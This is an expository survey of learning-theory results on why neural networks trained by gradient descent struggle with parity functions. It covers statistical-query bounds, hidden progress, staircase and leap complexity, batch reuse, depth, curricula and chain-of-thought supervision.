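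The first experiments used 10-bit targets, each a sum of five parities with equal coefficients, one of each size from 1 to 5. The training data were 200 of the 1,024 possible strings, chosen at random, and each result averages 125 runs. An unmodified five-layer network learned the small parities first and never learned the large ones. It also put weight on small parities that were not in the target. The exact penalty, which Aghazadeh and colleagues had proposed earlier, recovered all five parities, and HashWH came closer to that result as b increased. On targets of 25, 50 and 100 bits, HashWH outperformed the unmodified network at every training-set size.

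These training strings were a random sample of the whole space, so the experiments, unlike those with withheld patterns, do not isolate a choice between interpolators. An ordinary network may have missed the large parities only because it could not find them in 200 examples. The experiments do show that low degree can be the wrong criterion for real data. Gorji and colleagues tested HashWH on three protein datasets and one dataset of graphics-processor settings, with between 40 and 2,000 training examples. It beat the ordinary network and standard alternatives such as random forests in nearly every case, though sometimes by less than on the artificial targets. For two of the datasets, they also fitted a sparse sum of parities and found that deleting the terms with the smallest coefficients first preserved more test accuracy than deleting the highest-degree terms first.

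For XOR with (−1, −1) withheld, such a penalty would favor the intended rule, x₀x₁, whose absolute coefficients sum to 1, over x₀ + x₁ − 1, whose absolute coefficients sum to 3. For the four-bit parity, the sums are 1 and 17. In the pointer example, which has a frozen bit, the penalty cannot separate the intended rule from the substitute. Moving a coefficient from x₂x₃ to x₃ leaves the sum unchanged, so both rules score 2.

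A criterion that separates the intended pointer rule from its substitute has to involve something other than the size of the coefficients. Abbe and colleagues suggested description length in 2022. The intended rule always multiplies two neighboring bits, while the substitute multiplies two bits in one case and copies a single bit in the other, so the intended rule may have the shorter description even though its degree profile is larger. In the 2024 paper they made a preliminary attempt at this, using a penalty that favors symmetry.

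## Why gradient descent struggles to find parities

A preference for one rule over another matters only if training can reach both. Parities are the standard case in which a network can represent a rule exactly and still fail to learn it. The parity of two bits, for instance, depends only on their sum s, which is −2, 0 or 2. Three ReLU units that take s as input reproduce it:

x₁x₂ = [s + 3]₊ − 2[s + 2]₊ + 2[s]₊,

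where [z]₊ is the ReLU of z. The same trick works for larger parities. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, note that k + 1 such units are enough for the parity of k bits.

Finding such weights by training is much harder. *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (2018) describes deep networks whose weights the researchers set by hand to compute parity as a tree of XORs, on inputs of 16 to 128 bits. They then added random noise to the weights and trained the networks. Above a certain noise level, training never recovered the hand-built solution and the test error stayed large, even when training could change only the weights that solution used.

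Nearly flat regions of the loss are a bigger obstacle than bad local minima, where every small change to the weights raises the loss. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) considers a tree-shaped network that can represent the parity of all n bits, and proves that no spurious local minimum (of minimum norm) blocks the way to that solution. A downhill path exists even from a state in which the network has half learned the parity. But any such path has order at least n/2, so the loss hardly falls at first and its gradient is close to zero.

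### The gradient barely depends on the target

The difficulty follows from the orthogonality of parities. Suppose the target is the parity χ_S on an unknown set S, and all strings are equally likely. The network outputs p(x), and the loss is ½(p(x) − χ_S(x))². Write gⱼ(x) for the derivative of the output with respect to the weight wⱼ. The average gradient for that weight is then

E[p(x)gⱼ(x)] − E[χ_S(x)gⱼ(x)].

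The first term is the same whatever S is. Only the second depends on the target, and it is the Fourier coefficient of gⱼ on S. By Parseval's identity, the squares of all 2ⁿ coefficients of gⱼ add up to E[gⱼ(x)²]. If S is a random set, the expected square of the second term is therefore E[gⱼ(x)²]/2ⁿ. Adding this up over all the weights gives

expected squared signal = G²/2ⁿ, where G² = E[Σⱼ gⱼ(x)²].

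Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved a bound of this form in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. The proof assumes nothing about the architecture except that G is finite, so the bound also holds for deeper or wider networks.

The typical signal is G/2^(n/2), which is about one part in 33,000 of G for 30 bits and about one part in 10¹⁵ for 100 bits. Estimating the gradient from a batch of B examples adds noise of around G/√B, so the signal matches the noise only when B is about 2ⁿ, the number of possible strings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer, 10n units wide, on randomly chosen parities. At around 30 bits, accuracy no longer rose above chance in any reasonable time.

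Orthogonality also means that a partly correct guess at the relevant bits predicts the label no better than a completely wrong one. If the target is a parity of ten bits, a guess with nine of them right agrees with the label on exactly half of all strings, and so does a guess with none right. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning* (2023) concludes that the learner might have to search through every candidate set of bits.

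Gradient descent also struggles with parities computed from images. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network k small images, each containing one straight line. The label was the parity of the number of lines that sloped a certain way. A network trained on that label alone learned much more slowly than one also trained on the slope of each line, and when k was large enough, the label-only network made no progress. Intermediate answers also help explain why the recurrent networks of He and colleagues succeeded, since each new running parity is the XOR of just two bits, the previous parity and the next input bit.

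### Statistical queries and Gaussian elimination

The general theory comes from Kearns's *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998), which defines a learner that receives averages over the data instead of individual examples. The learner chooses a function φ(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of φ to within a tolerance τ. Gradient descent on the average loss fits this definition because each entry of the gradient is, up to a scale factor, an average of this kind.

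A short calculation shows why parities defeat such a learner. Since y is either +1 or −1, any query has the form φ₀(x) + yφ₁(x), and its average is

E[φ₀(x)] + φ̂₁(S).

The squared coefficients φ̂₁(S) sum to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² sets can have a coefficient larger than τ in magnitude. For every other S, E[φ₀(x)] is an acceptable answer, and the learner learns from it only that S is not one of those sets. Each query thus eliminates at most 1/τ² of the 2ⁿ candidates, so the learner needs roughly τ²·2ⁿ queries. With τ = 0.001, that is about a billion queries for 50 bits and 10²⁴ for 100 bits. Zhao states the bound, which is due to Blum and colleagues, as requiring either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance.

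| Bits (n) | All parities | Parities of 3 bits | Parities of 10 bits | Examples for Gaussian elimination (2n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 million | 1,140 | 184,756 | 40 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 4,060 | 30 million | 60 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 19,600 | 10 billion | 100 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 161,700 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 200 |

The last column is small because parity is easy for a learner that can look at single examples. With 0/1 bits, let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. Each example is then a linear equation in the unknowns sᵢ, modulo 2. For example, if 110 and 011 have label 1 and 111 has label 0, the equations are s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. Subtracting the first from the third gives s₃ = 1, then the second gives s₂ = 0 and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the target is the parity of bits 1 and 3. For n bits, Gaussian elimination solves the system in about n³ operations,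 and 2n random examples fail to determine S with probability below 2⁻ⁿ.

Averaging destroys the information that Gaussian elimination uses. But elimination depends on clean labels, since a single wrong label adds a false equation to the system. For labels with random errors, *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000) gives an algorithm that is only slightly faster than exponential.

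### Sparse parities and hidden progress

If the target parity involves only k of the n bits and k is small, the number of candidates grows like nᵏ instead of 2ⁿ, and training can succeed. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30, with fresh random strings at every step. For each of 15 main configurations and every problem size, at least one learning rate led to 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n that depended on k, which is close to the best that any statistical-query method can do, although the exponent increased on larger problems.

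In most of these runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. The timing doesn't fit a blind search that eventually succeeds by luck, although the pattern looks like one. A random search sometimes succeeds almost at once, but none of the networks did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which random examples followed.

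What happens during the plateau is visible in a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. Use the correlation loss, which is minus the product of label and output. The gradient for weight i is then

−E[χ_S(x) · xᵢ · 1(x₁ + … + xₙ > 0)],

where 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If bit i belongs to S, multiplying by xᵢ removes it from the parity and leaves k − 1 bits. If it doesn't, the multiplication adds it and makes k + 1. The indicator is the majority function up to a constant and a factor of ½, so the gradient is half a Fourier coefficient of majority, at degree k − 1 for relevant bits and k + 1 for irrelevant ones. In majority, the coefficients at low degrees shrink as the degree rises. The relevant bits therefore get the larger gradients, and Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap. For n = 51, the formula for the spectrum of majority gives these sizes:

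| Bits in the parity (k) | Gradient, relevant bit | Gradient, irrelevant bit | Examples before sampling noise falls to the relevant gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 160 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 380,000 |
| 6 | 0.00007 | 0.000008 | 93 million |

The gap exists from the first step, but it is small, and training has to amplify it. Barak and colleagues analyzed this amplification exactly in a network that multiplies k weighted sums together, each over its own block of bits with one relevant bit per block. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. For k = 3 and weights that start at 1, this means dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t). The weight reaches only 10 by t = 0.9, then grows without bound as t approaches 1. They proved that such a network spends nearly all of its training time with an error of 49% or more. In ordinary networks,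 they found that the weights moved steadily further from their starting values during the plateau, while the loss stayed nearly flat.

Their proof for ordinary two-layer networks requires starting weights of ±1 and batches whose size grows like nᵏ, though the experiments worked without either. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) has since proved that a variant of stochastic gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient entry succeeds with about nᵏ⁻¹ examples.

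### When the target is one known parity

All the lower bounds so far concern a parity picked from a large family. They don't explain why ordinary networks also fail in practice on the parity of all n bits, which is no easier for them than other parities. There is only one such function, so a program that always outputs it has "learned" it without any data.

*An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to deal with a single target. It measures how strongly any unit in the untrained network correlates with the target. If the correlation is negligible, the paper proves that noisy gradient descent on a fully connected network fails to learn the target once irrelevant bits are added to the input. The proof needs the irrelevant bits because they turn one function into a family of functions that differ in which bits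 are relevant. Without them, the full parity would not produce a family, since reordering its bits gives the same function.

Shoshani and Shamir closed this gap for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Their theorem assumes Gaussian starting weights, a little Gaussian noise at each step, and the correlation loss, for which a perfect network scores −1 and a useless one 0. For any fixed parity of k bits, with k large enough, the loss stays within e^(−k/18) of zero with high probability unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in k. At ordinary settings, the theorem's constants require k to be about a thousand or more. Networks fail on far smaller parities, so the theorem describes the right behavior but its threshold is much higher than it needs to be.

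The proof uses the same Fourier coefficients as the hidden-progress argument. The gradient for a ReLU unit depends on the coefficients of a weighted majority vote, in which each bit has its own weight. Shoshani and Shamir proved that when the weights are Gaussian, the squared coefficient on k bits is below 6e^(−k/4) on average. For 101 bits, that makes the typical coefficient smaller than 0.00001. If all the weights are equal, the corresponding coefficient is 0.04, thousands of times larger. The Gaussian network receives almost no gradient, so the added noise dominates and the weights move at random.

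That comparison suggests making the full parity learnable by starting every weight at +1 or −1. Changing a weight's sign has the same effect as flipping the corresponding bit, which changes the full parity only by a sign, so every unit keeps the large coefficient that equal weights have. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer ReLU network with random ±1 starting weights perfectly learns the full parity, and parities that leave out only a fixed number of bits, in a number of steps polynomial in n. With the correlation loss and a fixed first layer, a single step on the full average gradient is enough, given on the order of n⁴ hidden units, or n² if the activation is capped.

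With Gaussian starting weights and everything else unchanged, the network still performs at chance after any polynomial number of steps. With ±1 starting weights, it can learn the full parity, even if Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of order 1/n is added to them. The analysis indicates that noise with a large enough constant standard deviation prevents learning, but it does not settle what happens between these two noise levels.

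The ±1 initialization doesn't help with parities of intermediate size. If both k and n − k grow with n, there are again too many candidate parities, and large-batch training with limited precision fails from any initialization that treats the input bits alike.

### Networks that do learn parity

These lower bounds apply to gradients that average over many examples and carry some noise. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) showed that both conditions matter. The results therefore do not prove that no architecture trained by stochastic gradient descent can learn parity, although people sometimes summarize them that way.

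They designed a network whose starting weights contain the circuits of a general-purpose computer. When the network is trained on one example at a time, the gradient steps write chosen bits into chosen weights, which serve as memory. The network can then run any efficient learning algorithm on the examples, including Gaussian elimination. Its starting weights don't depend on which parity is the target, and it tolerates moderate noise. But with the full average gradient, no network of polynomial size learns parities in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, even if the noise added at each step has variance only 2^(−n/10).

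The batch size at which averaging weakens gradient descent depends on how finely the gradients are rounded. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, considered gradients between −1 and 1, rounded to multiples of ρ and averaged over batches of b examples. If bρ is below ⅛, some network can extract single examples from the batch gradient and imitate any learning algorithm. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², gradient descent is no stronger than a statistical-query learner. For ρ = 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.001), the first condition holds for batches of fewer than 128 examples, and the second requires more than a million.

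Ordinary training with small batches can therefore fall outside the statistical-query bound. That doesn't make it likely to succeed, because nobody trains networks initialized to act as a computer. For standard networks, the evidence that training fails comes from experiments and theorems about particular designs, such as Shoshani and Shamir's. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) studies a function from number theory that depends on whether a number has an even or odd number of prime factors. The paper states the same limit for its lower bound, which covers noisy gradient descent but does not rule out success by another training method.

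A less contrived exception changes the architecture and the data together. Larue, Dufrène and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High-Dimensional Parity Functions with Product Networks using Gradient Descent*, used a unit that multiplies its inputs. With 0/1 bits, its output is

½[1 − ∏(1 − 2wᵢxᵢ)],

which equals the parity on S if wᵢ is 1 for the bits in S and 0 for the rest. They trained it on sparse strings, in which each of the N bits is 1 with probability 1/N. About 37% of such strings contain exactly one 1. If that 1 is at position i, the output is simply wᵢ, and the label is 1 if bit i belongs to S and 0 if it doesn't. Each of these examples therefore pulls one weight straight toward its correct value. The method worked for inputs of up to 100,000 bits.

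This contradicts no theorem, because parities are not orthogonal on sparse strings. On such strings, two parities whose sets differ in m bits have a correlation of (1 − 2/N)ᵐ. For N = 100, that is 0.98 if they differ in one bit and 0.82 if they differ in ten, so a nearly correct set now scores almost as well as the correct one. This advantage disappears as the strings get denser. In experiments with 10 to 1,000 bits, training was fastest when each bit was 1 with probability about 2.25/N, and above about 7/N it made little progress within 25,000 steps. On uniformly random strings, finding the relevant bits remains exponentially hard for this unit too.

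A comparison on 16 bits shows that the architecture and the data made separate contributions. Larue and colleagues trained the product unit, which has 16 weights, and an MLP with about 300,000 weights on the same sparse strings. The product unit was right on all 65,536 possible inputs after fewer than 1,000 steps, having seen less than 2% of them. The MLP soon fitted the strings it had seen, but its accuracy over all strings stayed near 50% until it had seen a large share of them. Sparse strings make the relevant bits easy to identify, but they don't determine how an ordinary network handles strings that contain many 1s. The product unit handles these correctly because its form restricts it to a parity.

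### What the network learns instead

A network that can't find the parity may still learn chance patterns in its training data. In a sample of 1,000 random 30-bit strings, each labeled with the parity of all 30 bits, smaller parities correlate slightly with the label by chance. The strongest correlation among the 465 parities of one or two bits is typically about 0.1. Because an ordinary network responds mostly to low-degree terms, these chance correlations influence its gradient far more than the true rule does. A large network can combine enough of them to fit the whole training set and still do no better than chance on new strings.

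A network that has memorized its training set can still learn a sparse parity later. Barak and colleagues reused a small training set and added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Some networks reached zero training error first and became accurate on new strings only much later, a delay known as grokking. In Larue and colleagues' 16-bit experiment, the MLP trained on uniformly random strings also eventually became accurate, but only after it had seen essentially every string. At 50 bits, that would take at least 10¹⁵ examples.

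Real training data usually contain correlations that are not accidents of sampling. Suppose the intended rule is a 30-bit parity and some other bit matches the label in 60% of cases. That is a correlation of 0.2, which is detectable in a batch of a few hundred examples. Gradient descent will learn it almost immediately, and the network will score 60% on held-out data from the same source, where the intended rule would score 100%. Collecting more of the same data only makes the spurious bit easier to learn. Smaller parities inside the target would give training a legitimate first step, and an intended rule as small as an XOR can eventually compete with a spurious bit, but a large parity on its own provides no such first step and is too large to compete.

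## Functions that can be learned one step at a time

A large parity becomes much easier to learn when the target also contains smaller parities of the same bits. Compare

f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and g = x₁x₂x₃.

Both functions have degree 3 and depend on three of the n input bits. A method with fixed features, such as the random features model, needs on the order of n³ examples to learn either one. In *The merged-staircase property* (2022), Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz proved that a network whose first layer is also trained can learn f, but not g, from a number of examples proportional to n.

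### How one bit exposes the next

A single unit is enough to show the difference. Let its output be σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃) with σ(z) = (1 + z)³, and use the correlation loss. Gradient descent then pushes weight i upward in proportion to

E[target(x) · σ′(w·x) · xᵢ].

When all the weights are zero, σ′ is the constant 3, so this signal is three times the target's Fourier coefficient on bit i alone. For f, that gives 3 for bit 1 and 0 for the other two bits. Once w₁ reaches ½, σ′ equals 3.75 + 3x₁. The 3x₁ term brings the coefficient of f on x₁x₂ into the average, so bit 2 also gets a signal. Once w₂ has also grown, σ′ contains an x₁x₂ term, which brings in the coefficient on x₁x₂x₃ and gives bit 3 a signal.

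| Weights on bits 1, 2, 3 | Signals for bits 1, 2, 3 when the target is f | Signals when the target is g |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| ½, 0, 0 | 3.75, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| ½, ½, 0 | 7.5, 4.5, 1.5 | 0, 0, 1.5 |

With g as the target, bit 3 gets a signal only when bits 1 and 2 already have weight, and nothing moves their weights away from zero. Real networks start from small random weights, so g produces a faint initial signal, which lets training find a sparse parity slowly. For a parity of k bits, this signal is of order n^(−(k−1)/2).

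### Staircases and leap

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea in *The staircase property* for nested chains, in which each parity adds a single bit to a smaller one, as in f. They proved that deep networks can learn such functions in polynomial time, but their proof applies to networks with sparse layers, trained by an unusual method that adjusts individual weights in turn.

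The merged-staircase property is more permissive. List the sets S₁, S₂, … on which the target has nonzero coefficients. The target has the property if some ordering of these sets satisfies

|Sᵢ ∖ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)| ≤ 1 for every i.

Each new parity may thus contain at most one bit that no earlier parity contained. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ qualifies, even though its degree jumps from 1 to 4, because the last term contains no new bits.

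Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this yes-or-no property into a number. The leap of a function is the largest number of new bits that any term adds, under the ordering that makes this number smallest:

Leap(f) = min over orderings of maxᵢ |Sᵢ ∖ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|.

| Function | Leap | Term that sets it |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | every term adds one bit |
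| Majority of three bits | 1 | the single bits come first, and x₁x₂x₃ adds none |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ | 2 | x₃x₄ |
| Four-bit pointer rule | 2 | the first term, x₂x₃ or x₃x₄ |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | x₁x₂x₃ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ | 4 | the last term, which adds bits 4 to 7 |

Functions with the merged-staircase property are exactly those of leap 1 (or 0, if they are constant).

### From leap to training time

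The 2022 theorem concerns targets that depend on a fixed number of bits while n grows. It assumes uniformly random inputs, squared-error loss, and a two-layer mean-field network that sees each example only once. The network can learn a target from order n examples only if the target has a leap of 1. A leap of 1 is also sufficient, except for a set of target coefficients of measure zero.

One exception, easy to work out by hand, is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. This function has leap 1, but swapping bit 1 with bit 2 and bit 3 with bit 4 leaves it unchanged. In the limit that the theorem analyzes, all first-layer weights start at zero, so every unit keeps equal weights on bits 1 and 2, and equal weights on bits 3 and 4. Such a network gives x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ equal coefficients, so its squared error can never fall below 1. Slightly changing one of the function's coefficients removes the symmetry.

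For larger leaps, the 2023 paper conjectures that training needs about

n^max(Leap − 1, 1)

steps, up to logarithmic factors, and that fewer are not enough. The conjecture again assumes a fixed number of relevant bits, the squared loss, a fresh example at every step, and coefficients outside a set of measure zero. The network must be fully connected, of polynomial size, and start from random weights that favor no direction. This last condition rules out networks that start out as a disguised computer. For targets on six bits, the conjecture gives these numbers, with constants and logarithms left out:

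| Target | Leap | Examples with fixed features | Examples with a trained network | The latter for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | n⁶ | n⁵ | 10 billion |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | n⁶ | n² | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | n⁶ | n | 100 |

Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for Gaussian inputs and certain targets, using two-layer networks trained one layer at a time with an extra step to keep the weights bounded. For binary inputs, the conjecture is supported by experiments and by a matching lower bound for learners that use only correlations with the label. In one experiment, a 300-unit network learned the target x₁ + x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₉ + x₁⋯x₁₄ on 100-bit strings. The error fell in drops separated by plateaus. The network learned x₁ in roughly n steps. The next two terms add four bits each and took about n³ steps each, while the last adds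 five bits and took about n⁴.

The same ordering appears with continuous inputs. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), the target is the sum of two ReLU units. Training first finds the direction midway between them, which has leap 1, and then the direction that separates them, which has leap 2.

CART, a standard greedy method for building decision trees, splits the data on one variable at a time, so it relies on variables that are informative by themselves. According to *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024), CART needs exponentially many examples for any leap above 1, while a two-layer network needs about n^(Leap−1).

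Leap is a poor guide to how hard a function is to learn when the number of relevant bits is large. The function x₁ + … + x₃₀ + x₁x₂⋯x₃₀ has leap 1, because a network can find all 30 relevant positions from the single-bit terms. The network must still build a 30-bit parity from them, which Abbe and colleagues note may be hard for an ordinary network.

### Reusing data or changing the loss

With the squared loss and fresh data, gradient descent learns about the label y only through its correlations with functions of the input. For some targets, a function of y would be more informative than y. Take

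y = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃,

which has leap 2. No single bit correlates with y, but

y² = 3 + 2x₁ + 2x₃ + 2x₁x₃,

so bits 1 and 3 each correlate with y². A learner with access to y² could find these two bits separately and then reach bit 2 through x₁x₂.

Training twice on the same batch gives the network this kind of access. In the first step, each example shifts the weights by an amount that depends on its label y. In the second step, the input to each unit for that example therefore depends partly on y. So does σ′, and the gradient includes terms in y², y³ and so on. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) proved for Gaussian inputs that two steps on one batch are enough to start learning many functions outside the staircase class. The batch size only has to grow in proportion to n, whatever the leap. This disproved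 a conjecture in the 2023 leap paper about how much reuse could help.

The experiments used 5,000 inputs and 15,000 examples, with labels that depended on one hidden weighted sum z of the inputs. When the label was z³ − 3z, a network that reused its batch learned the direction of z in two steps, while a network that saw only fresh batches learned nothing. Neither network could learn z⁴ − 6z² + 3, because that function has the same value at z and −z, so no transformation of the label correlates with z.

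*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) proves that a two-layer network with batch reuse can learn any fixed polynomial of one such sum from roughly n examples. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) uses the name "grand staircase" for the larger class of functions that batch reuse makes easy to learn. In *The Generative Leap*, Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) defined a version of the leap that allows any transformation of the label. This leap is never larger than the original, and for Gaussian inputs it determines how many examples a broad class of efficient algorithms needs to find the relevant directions.

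A different loss can have a similar effect on fresh data. The gradient of the absolute error depends on whether y lies above or below the prediction, which is not a linear function of y. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, proved that gradients of this loss are as informative as unrestricted statistical queries. For some real-valued targets on P bits, unrestricted queries lower the leap from P − 1 to 1.

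Parities don't benefit from either change in this way, so learning a large one requires something else. A parity's label y is always +1 or −1, so every function of y has the form a + by, and transforming the label adds no information. Joshi and colleagues confirm that the two kinds of leap are equal for such labels.

### Hierarchical staircases and depth

Depth becomes important when the number of relevant bits grows with n. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, studied hierarchical staircases. The learner starts with the single bits, and every parity in the target must be a product of at most D parities that are already available, where D is a fixed number. With D = 2, the degree can double at each level. An example on eight bits has three levels:

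- x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

The target is a weighted sum of the three levels, scaled so that each has a third of the Fourier weight. The same pattern on n bits has log₂ n levels. Its leap is 2 for every n because the pairs in the first level contain all the bits, so the only difficulty is building the large products.

Ren and colleagues proved that, for large n, networks with a constant number of layers have a root-mean-square error of at least ¼ on these targets if they have polynomial width, weight matrices of limited magnitude, and smooth activations such as tanh. Under those conditions, a shallow network is close to a polynomial of degree well below √n, whereas at least a third of the target's Fourier weight is at degree √n or higher. The shallow ReLU construction for parity does not contradict the theorem because its weights exceed the limit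 and ReLU is not smooth.

A network with about log₂ n layers can learn the whole class. Each layer forms products of the parities found so far, keeps those that appear in the target, and passes them to the next layer. With 1,024 bits, the target has 1,023 parities out of 2¹⁰²⁴ possible ones, and each layer needs to test only about 2.1 million candidates. Training uses coordinate descent, one layer at a time, so the theorem doesn't establish whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent would find the same hierarchy.

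In *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for Gaussian inputs, though the result depends on a conjecture. Their simplest target applies one quadratic map to the output of another. Learning it with fixed features takes about n⁴ examples, while a three-layer method should need about n^(2+ε), where n^ε is the number of intermediate features. They fitted each layer with an explicit matrix calculation instead of gradient descent.

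### A step toward the rule or a replacement for it

A low-degree term that a network learns early may be a step toward the faithful solution, if it is part of the intended rule, or a shortcut, if it replaces a larger part of that rule. The two can look identical at the start of training. Suppose one target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, and another is x₁x₂ with bit 2 frozen at +1 during training. In both cases, x₁ has a coefficient of 1 on the training data, and the network learns it first.

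The two cases differ in the error that remains after the network learns x₁. In the staircase, x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is still unexplained, and this error drives the next step. With the frozen bit, the error is already zero, so nothing drives further learning.

A gap in the data can also lower the leap of the training problem. The pointer rule has leap 2, but when bit 2 is frozen it matches the substitute on the training data, and the substitute's terms x₃, x₃x₄, x₁x₃ and x₁x₃x₄ have leap 1. The effect is larger for parities, since a ten-bit parity with eight bits frozen is a two-bit parity on the training data. If a network learns quickly even though the intended rule has a large leap, an easier rule may fit the training data.

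A few counterexamples can turn the replacement back into a step. Let the target be x₁x₂, with bit 2 equal to −1 in 1% of examples. The average of x₂ is then μ = 0.98, and

x₁x₂ = μx₁ + x₁(x₂ − μ).

This function is a staircase in x₁ and the centered bit x₂ − μ. A network that has learned only 0.98x₁ gets the sign right on 99% of examples, with a squared error of about 0.04. It can learn bit 2 only from that small remaining error, so the second step is learnable but its training signal is weak.

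### Supplying steps through the data

The Degree-Curriculum algorithm of Abbe and colleagues, which admits strings with more and more −1s in stages, deliberately uses replacements as steps. The min-degree interpolators for a four-bit parity show what a network with an exact low-degree bias would learn at each stage:

| Most −1s allowed | Constant | Each single bit | Each pair | Each triple | All four bits |
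|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The lower-degree terms are not part of the target and have to disappear by the end, but they are useful because they involve only the relevant bits. At the first stage, each relevant bit has a coefficient of 1 and each irrelevant bit has a coefficient of 0, so the network can find the relevant bits one at a time. Stopping training at any stage before the last would produce a shortcut.

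Abbe and colleagues tested the algorithm on the parity of 16 bits with an MLP, training first on strings with up to 4 −1s, then up to 8, 12 and 16. They moved to the next stage when the training loss fell below 0.001. For a fair comparison, they trained the same network on the same examples without the curriculum, and used the learning rate that worked best for ordinary training. The curriculum reduced the number of examples the network needed. On 30 bits, with a stage for every possible number of −1s, the curriculum succeeded with fewer than 100,000 examples, while ordinary training failed even with 100,000.

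Both experiments used uniformly random examples, which limits how much the early stages can contribute. About 4% of 16-bit strings have at most four −1s. Among 100,000 random 30-bit strings, only about three do, so the first stages of the longer curriculum were nearly empty. Abbe and colleagues expect the method to work better when the learner can request strings with few −1s.

The order of the examples can also carry information. If only one bit flips between two consecutive strings and the parity changes, the parity must include that bit. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) considers data from a random walk, in which each string differs slightly from the previous one. With a loss that links consecutive examples, a two-layer ReLU network provably learns any parity of fixed size in a number of steps proportional to n. In an experiment on a parity of 5 bits out of 50, a four-layer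 network trained on one example at a time learned from random-walk data even with the ordinary squared loss, a case the theory does not cover.

### Supplying steps as labels

Giving the network each running product as a label provides the missing steps more directly, because each step is then only an XOR of two values the network already has. For a parity of ten bits out of 100, it has to find the right pair among 5,000 to 6,000 at each step, instead of the right set of ten among 1.7 × 10¹³.

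Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that a recurrent network can learn parities in polynomial time when it is trained with the intermediate results. The same holds for any task that splits into polynomially many simple subtasks, provided that each subtask depends on a fixed number of earlier results.

In language models, the corresponding technique is chain of thought, where the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a one-layer Transformer can learn a parity in a single gradient step if it receives the correct earlier products while it learns each new one. If it has to use its own earlier products, it can still learn efficiently with extra data that help it check them. Wen and colleagues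 (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, studied a Transformer that could represent the parity with or without intermediate steps. It needed exponentially many examples to learn the parity without the steps and polynomially many with them, which showed that the benefit doesn't come from added expressive power.

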